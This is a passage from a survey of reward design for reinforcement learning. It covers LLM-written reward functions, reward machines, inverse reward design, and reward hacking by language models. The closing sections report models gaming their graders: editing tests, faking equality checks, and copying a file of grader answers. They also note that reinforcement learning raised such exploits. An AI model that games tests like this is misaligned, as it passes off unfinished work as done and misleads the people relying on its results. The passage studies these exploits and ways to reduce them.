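Language models can write the structure of a reward program as well as its numbers. The best-known method is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
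3. The system scores the policies with a task metric, such as the forward speed of a walking robot, and keeps the best reward function.
4. The language model reads statistics from that function's training run and writes 16 new versions.

Five rounds take 80 training runs. In 2023, Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

Bratman and colleagues distinguished the metric from the reward that guides the learner towards a good score. Eureka automates the writing of that reward, but a person has to supply the metric, which serves as the specification.

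More recent methods mostly improve the search. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, point out that Eureka builds only on the best reward from the latest round, so one bad round can lose a good design. Their system keeps the five best rewards it has ever found. It also gives the language model three different roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining rewards that already work. They compared it on six robot tasks with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree. A score of 0 means no better than training on a bare success signal, and 1 means as good as training on the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. The last column can be calculated from their published results:

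| Reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the benchmark's designers | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

In the cabinet task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The designers' reward does badly there, so R2E scores 8.1 on this task alone, more than half of its total. On the other five tasks, the generated rewards are still better on average than the designers', but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

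*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings the method closer to ordinary software engineering. Its language model maintains a pool of reusable modules instead of rewriting one long function. Each module rewards one aspect of the behaviour and has a specification with a name, typed inputs and an English description of its purpose. The model writes the specification before the code. In later rounds, it can change a module's code and keep its specification, or replace both if the specification was flawed. The reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. The weights depend partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely each module's reward correlated with the task metric during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

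MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the best rival's on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues class as locomotion, and 6.6% above the best rival's on ten manipulation tasks for two robot hands. However, it came first on only four of the locomotion tasks and two of the manipulation tasks. In a test on three tasks, removing the pool cut performance to 73% of the full system's, while switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the older GPT-4o cut it to 41%. The choice of language model therefore mattered more than the modules. The results can't be compared directly with R2E's, because Eureka scores 12.35 on the walking task Ant in one paper and 6.59 in the other.

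The specifications in MLREF help organise the language model's work, but they have no formal meaning. If a module called "keep the cup upright" rewards the wrong angle, the system has no test that compares the code with the description, so it can detect only that training went badly.

Training a policy for every candidate also takes a lot of computation. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) first checks how each candidate ranks a collection of recorded runs of a robot crossing a crowd. A good reward should rank successful runs highest, then runs that made progress, then collisions. This check resembles the score that Muslimani and colleagues provided to human designers, and it takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Candidates then go through short training runs and finally a few full ones. With the resulting reward, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, against 89.4% with an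 established hand-designed reward and 86.7% with Eureka. It collided in 4.5% of trials, against 7.9% with the hand-designed reward. But the share of time it spent inside people's personal space, a secondary measure in the paper, rose from 4.2% to 7.7%.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a metric nor a description of the task. A vision-language model compares images from two agents' runs and judges which did better, and a tournament of these comparisons selects the reward programs to keep. This suits a robot exploring an unfamiliar place before anyone has given it a task. For a robot that does have a task, this method would replace the user's standard of success with the model's guess, and Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives.

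### Language models that write reward machines

A language model can also write a formal specification. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the states and transitions of a reward machine, Python functions that detect the relevant events, and a short English instruction for each state. A critic model reviews the draft over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. The policy receives an embedding of the current instruction. Similar instructions have similar embeddings, so what the policy learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one.

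On three long grid-world tasks with keys and doors, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the same learning algorithm without them made no progress. In a 3D world based on Minecraft, the machine split the task of mining a diamond into steps, starting with gathering wood, stone and iron. An agent with the machine learned the whole sequence, while one with only the final reward made little progress. After training on two tasks, an agent also solved a third that combined familiar steps, without further training. These results are averages over only three training runs.

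Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the quality of the machines by having open models of different sizes write them for 1,000 tasks. Larger models were much more reliable. But another language model graded the machines, and it could overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

*RM-VLM* uses a stricter test. Its language model wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks, such as visiting six objects in the order red, blue, green. The researchers then checked whether each machine gave the same rewards as an expert's on every sequence of labels. Of the 120 machines, 114 did and six were malformed, a relatively harmless error because a program can detect it before training starts. When the language model received the expert's list of propositions instead of inventing its own, all 120 machines were correct. The instructions were short and clear, though, so the test doesn't show how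 the model would handle an ambiguous one, such as the request for coffee.

A correct reward machine is useless if the agent can't tell when the machine's propositions are true. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a boss telling you to throw away the "blick" when you don't know what a blick is. It trains detectors on recorded runs with correct labels, so the agent can then compute its own rewards for any reward machine that uses those labels. ARM-FM avoids the problem by writing detectors that read the simulator's internal state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. RM-VLM instead queries a vision-language model about each image.

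The answers were 99.6% accurate on a simple grid but much less accurate in a simulated scene with a robot arm. For "the window is fully open", they were 59% accurate, which is worse than always answering "no". That would have been right 64% of the time, because the window was fully open in only 36% of the images.

To cope with such errors, RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label. The machine also includes physical facts, such as that the robot must unlock the drawer before opening it, so a false report of an open drawer can't by itself complete the task. This raised the success rate from 59% to 98% when the task was to open the drawer and the window. When the task was to close and lock both, the robot succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with correct labels. The method needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often the vision-language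 model is wrong.

Even with imperfect labels, training with the machine worked better than training on the vision-language model's judgment of whether the whole task was complete. Agents learning to put a cube in the drawer succeeded 87% of the time with the machine, compared with 2% using the model's overall judgment. Experts wrote all the machines used in training, so the experiments test the translation and the training separately but not together.

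### What there is to check

| Method | What people supply | Check before training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch with holes | Program structure, constraints, demonstrations | The numbers satisfy the constraints | The agent behaves like the expert |
| Questions about runs | Answers | The formula agrees with every answer | None |
| Eureka, R2E and MLREF | Description, simulator code, task metric | The code runs | Score on the task metric |
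| EvoNav | Seed reward, recorded runs, metrics | The reward ranks recorded runs sensibly | Success and collision rates |
| ARM-FM | Description, simulator code | A critic model, and optionally a person, reviews the machine and detectors | The environment's own reward |
| RM-VLM | Description, recorded runs, some labels | The machine is well formed | Success rate |

A good score on the task metric shows that a Python reward led one learning algorithm to a good policy in one simulator. It doesn't show what the reward would favour elsewhere, and this may be hard to tell from the code, which may contain a dozen weighted terms whose combined effect is hard to predict. Someone who knows what the office robot should do can read a four-state machine and ask what happens if the robot breaks a vase after picking up the coffee. A program can answer such questions about the machine for every possible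 sequence of labels, which no procedure can do for arbitrary Python programs.

In ARM-FM, however, the functions that detect events are also Python. A mistake in the function for "drawer open" gives a correct machine the wrong meaning, and a reader who looks only at the diagram won't find the mistake. These functions are still easier to test than a whole reward function, since each checks whether one condition holds at one moment.

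Python's advantage is that a reward can use any quantity in the simulator, such as a joint's angle or a hand's speed, and balance it against others. This matters for tasks like turning an object between robot fingers, where the movement is much harder than the order of the steps. R2E's rewards did better than the designers' on two such tasks, but on one of them MLREF came last of the three methods in its own comparison. The main experiments on ARM-FM and RM-VLM don't compare them with a Eureka-style reward, so they can't show which approach produces better policies on the same task.

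A designer could also combine the two. A reward machine can specify the order of the steps and what the robot must avoid, while generated code estimates how close the robot is to finishing the current step. If that estimate enters the reward only as a shaping potential, errors in it can't change which policies are best. One version of RM-VLM uses a vision-language model's estimate of progress this way. It sped up early learning on some tasks but did not clearly improve final success.

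## If the specification is translated correctly, will the agent do what was meant?

A correct translation guarantees that the best policies for the reward are also best for the specification. Even with a correct translation, the office robot can go wrong in three ways. Its specification may leave out something people care about, its detectors may supply wrong labels, and training may produce a policy that does well in the training offices without having learned the task.

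### From the intention to the formula

The coffee formula, ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), doesn't require the robot to pick up coffee, because c means only that the robot is at the coffee machine. A robot that goes to the machine, picks up nothing and continues to the office satisfies the formula. This doesn't matter in the grid world, where the robot automatically gets a cup whenever it enters the coffee square. A physical robot would score as well for arriving empty-handed as for bringing coffee, and with any discounting it would score better, because skipping the pickup is faster.

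A standing order can fail in a different way. Let r mean that somebody requests coffee and v that the robot delivers it. The formula □(r → ◇v) requires a delivery after every request. A robot that parks in front of the order button satisfies it, since nobody can make a request. Engineers who verify hardware call this vacuous satisfaction. They check for it by replacing ◇v with "false" and testing again. If the new formula, which means "nobody ever requests coffee", also holds on every run, deliveries played no part in satisfying the original. But the check would miss a robot that blocks nine requests out of ten and serves the tenth.

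The formulas also permit any damage they don't mention, such as spilling coffee on the carpet or wedging a fire door open. An ordinary program's specification can be incomplete too, but the program only carries out its instructions. A learner searches through all possible behaviour, and nothing steers it away from harm that doesn't reduce its reward.

### The written reward as evidence

Under the usual semantics, the text of a reward function determines what the agent should maximise. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the text as evidence about what the function's author wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the author had in mind. The paper compares this to how people take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were.

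Their model assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the true reward, the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β V(w, w̃)) / (sum of the same expression over all rewards she could have written).

Here V(w, w̃) is the value, according to w, of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing w̃. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

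Suppose the training office has two routes. The short one takes four steps, two of them across a rug, and the long one takes six steps on bare floor. Every step carries a penalty of 1. The designer adds a penalty of 3 per rug square, so the robot takes the long route. The training office has no blue mats, and she gives them a value of 0 because she has never thought about them. The robot considers six possible true rewards, all equally likely at first, which combine a rug penalty of 0 or 3 with a blue mat value of −10, 0 or +10. Assume that the designer could have written any of the six, that β is 1 and that the robot always takes the best route.

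If rugs matter, the long route is worth −6 and the short one −10. Three of the six possible texts lead to each route, so the probability of the text she wrote is e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.33. If rugs don't matter, the short route is worth −4 and that probability falls to e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁴), or about 0.04. The robot therefore assigns a probability of about 89% to rugs mattering. It learns nothing about mats, because no value for mats would have changed its behaviour in an office without them.

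Now the robot moves to an office where a blue mat lies across the direct route:

| Route | Mat worth −10 | Mat worth 0 | Mat worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the mat, 6 steps | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Around the mat, 9 steps | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the reward as written crosses the mat, and so does one that maximises the average over the rewards its designer might have meant. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't change the route by itself, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case, which sends it around the mat.

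They tested the idea on grids where the designer considered dirt, grass and a target, but not the lava that covered 5% of the test maps. The inference kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than a literal reading did, even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

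This semantics has several costs:

- The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the blue mat is a charging pad worth +10, it still goes around.
- The list of possible rewards has to include something close to the true one.
- The inference requires solving a planning problem for many rewards that the designer might have written.
- The meaning is no longer in the text. The same line of code can mean different things depending on which offices its author had in mind, so comparing two reward functions requires more than reading them.

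The model of the designer is also optimistic, because it assumes her errors are independent and random, whereas most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same kind of error.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the robot more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. In the example, the reward for the first office gives odds of about 8 to 1 that rugs matter. A second rug penalty, written for a similar office, would raise the odds to about 68 to 1. A reward written for an office with a mat would give the robot its first evidence about mats.

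### When people change their minds

These methods assume that the designer has a fixed true reward, which she knows but can't write down. People often find out what they want only while building something. Suppose the office manager asks for fast deliveries, watches the robot roll into meetings, and decides that she would prefer a pot of coffee outside the meeting room at eleven. She didn't have this preference before she saw the robot work, so the robot could not have inferred it from her original text. If she writes rewards for two offices a month apart, the divide-and-conquer method treats both as evidence about a single intention, though her intention may have changed in between.

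Her deeper aim, such as a well-run office, may have stayed the same. But people revise deeper aims too, and a well-run office is much harder to specify than a cup of coffee.

Programmers face the same problem with all software, and they respond by keeping programs easy to change. A readable specification language makes the specification easy to change too, since the manager can edit a line and recompile. Training the agent again takes far more computation, which is another reason to want agents that can follow new formulas without retraining.

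### From the symbols to the world

The proofs in this field assume the labels are correct. On a physical robot, the labels come from detectors that make mistakes, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* calculates the effect on the coffee task. Two of the floor's 108 squares have coffee. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without it. If the robot visits every square once, it will make an average of 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones, so only 65% of detections (1.98 out of 3.04) are correct.

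The paper's method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state, as RM-VLM does. It also learns the machine from noisy recordings, and may leave some recordings unexplained if that allows a simpler machine. The experiments set the chance that a detection is correct at 100%, 90% or 80%. By the same arithmetic, even the 80% setting requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time on this floor.

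In the main office experiments, where only the sensors for the first items were noisy, Prob-IRM learned to fetch coffee, and to fetch coffee and mail, about as reliably as agents with a perfect hand-drawn machine. A method that assumed perfect labels did well without noise but much worse with it. At 80%, Prob-IRM agents could learn to visit three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of runs.

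When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the hand-drawn one. With the hand-drawn machine, each false report of coffee or the office slightly raised the estimated probability that the task was complete, and some episodes ended early as a result. This error built up more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not necessarily the best one for noisy labels.

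Repeated errors cause a further problem. If the sensor fires and the robot stays where it is for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. The calculation treats the three reports as independent, but they all come from the same square, so the last two add no new information.

Prob-IRM assumes that the learner always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success. A person could provide this information, but that person's judgement would then be the real specification. Even with this information, the learned machine can be wrong. If the task is to bring coffee to the office and the only route there passes the coffee, the method learns a machine that requires only reaching the office. That machine fits every run in this building, but in another building it would accept a robot that arrived without coffee.

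### From the reward to the policy

Even with a good formula and perfect labels, the guarantees describe a policy that maximises the reward, and a deep network may not learn one. A common way to train a network is the policy gradient, which after each action a in state s makes the update

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

G is the return that followed, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and α is a small step size. The update makes actions that preceded high returns more likely. The reward enters the update only through the multiplier G. The reward is normally not an input to the network, and the finished policy can run without it.

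Some AI alignment researchers conclude that reward shapes a network but does not generally become its goal. Suppose that in every office used for training, the coffee machine stands under the only red lamp. A network that heads for coffee then earns the same return as one that heads for red lamps. Training for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so what the network learns depends on which of these is easiest for it to learn.

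An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct, as Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles on the way. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it could not be detected from the agent's training scores.

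The convergence theorems for Q-learning don't contradict this, because they require thorough exploration, and a robot that explored that thoroughly would soon drive down the stairs. The theorems also cover only the environment in which the learner trains. But the argument is mainly about networks trained with policy gradients. A program that searches for high-reward plans while it runs does pursue its reward. Language models are a less clear case, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training could strengthen a tendency to reason about them.

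This weakens the compiler analogy further. Training resembles revising code until it passes a set of tests. How the code behaves in other cases depends on the programmer's habits.

But testers can also use a specification to check the finished policy, however it was trained. If a robot satisfies its formula in all of 299 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. The testers have to think to include offices where the coffee is not under the red lamp. Testing with the same formula and detectors also can't reveal that the formula omits the cup.

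In 2025 an AI safety researcher called for a separate field of reward function design, arguing that textbooks cover how to maximise a reward at length but say very little about what the reward should be, even though swapping two signs in a chess program's reward would train an expert at losing. The proposed field would study which rewards lead a network to acquire the motives people want, whereas work on specification languages mostly studies which rewards rank policies correctly. For example, a penalty for lying applies in practice only when somebody detects the lie, so training might strengthen either honesty or concealment. One objection is that earlier training and the choice of environment also shape what a network learns.

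### Language models and the programs that grade them

Developers now train language models with rewards that programs compute. For code, the program is usually a set of unit tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) attributes this to the tests' availability and their ability to check correctness automatically. For mathematics, the program can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. A wrong proof is therefore unlikely to pass, but the theorem may not express what was intended. For example, a theorem about all even prime numbers above 2 is trivially true because there are none. Unit tests are weaker than proof checkers because they examine only some of a program's possible inputs.

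*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily language models can pass such tests without fixing the bug. The models tried to write such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with reference fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Not every difference is an error, however. For Sonnet 5.5, the figure falls to 22% of the tasks when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

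Such patches also occur in real training data. Rajan examined 873 patches from the collection used to train a coding agent, all of which passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong fixes, though no person checked these verdicts. One patch detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Rajan makes no claim about how much this harms training, and cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points.

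*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models exploit graders by altering tests to contradict the written task. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks from large software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote objects that evaluate as equal to whatever the test compares them with.

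Exploits are rarer when an honest solution exists. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. One task was to extract certain records from a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the grader's answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight.

Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to exploit shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest exploit rate in Thaman's test, shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, which exploited shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases, though the two differ in more than reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. The rate of exploits rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled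 in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others, such as a customer-service test that checked whether the model withheld a rating link from angry customers. So training that mostly rewards mathematics and code may also make models more inclined to seek high scores elsewhere. Part of the increase occurred because some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to complete the tasks, honestly or otherwise.

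Clearer specifications helped, but by very different amounts. Zhong and colleagues tried stricter instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. They also tried giving it a way to end the task by asking for human help:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Exploits before | Exploits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
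| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Way to ask for help | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Way to ask for help | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Offering a way out made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Where it works, this is probably because pass-or-fail grading doesn't allow for an honest "this can't be done", just as the driving formula didn't allow for a car that stays parked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling models to avoid a particular exploit usually reduced it without eliminating it. They add that such instructions would probably help less in real use, where nobody knows all the possible exploits in advance. Listing everything the office robot must not break is difficult for the same reason.

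The wording of an instruction can affect how often a model exploits its grader, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a small experiment in which o3 exploited the grader in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation cut the number to three. Newer models do better, but the problem remains. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 45% of impossible coding problems, or 37.5% when the prompt told it not to. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 37.5% and 20%.

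The other remedy is to repair the grader. Rajan found that 62% of the extra tests a language model wrote for this purpose were faulty, because the reference fix failed them. The solution is to run every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and keep only those that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. These tests resemble the runs that Roy and Huang use to tell two formulas apart. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the coding agent's training data.

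Developers must also decide how much of the grader to show. Reward machines speed up learning by letting the learner read the reward program, which does no harm if the program is right but exposes any mistakes in it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that exploits by o3 were more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as on another set, though the first set may also have been harder. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful exploits to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Thaman made narrower changes, such as removing the file with the grader's answers, and cut exploits by 88% with no loss of task success.
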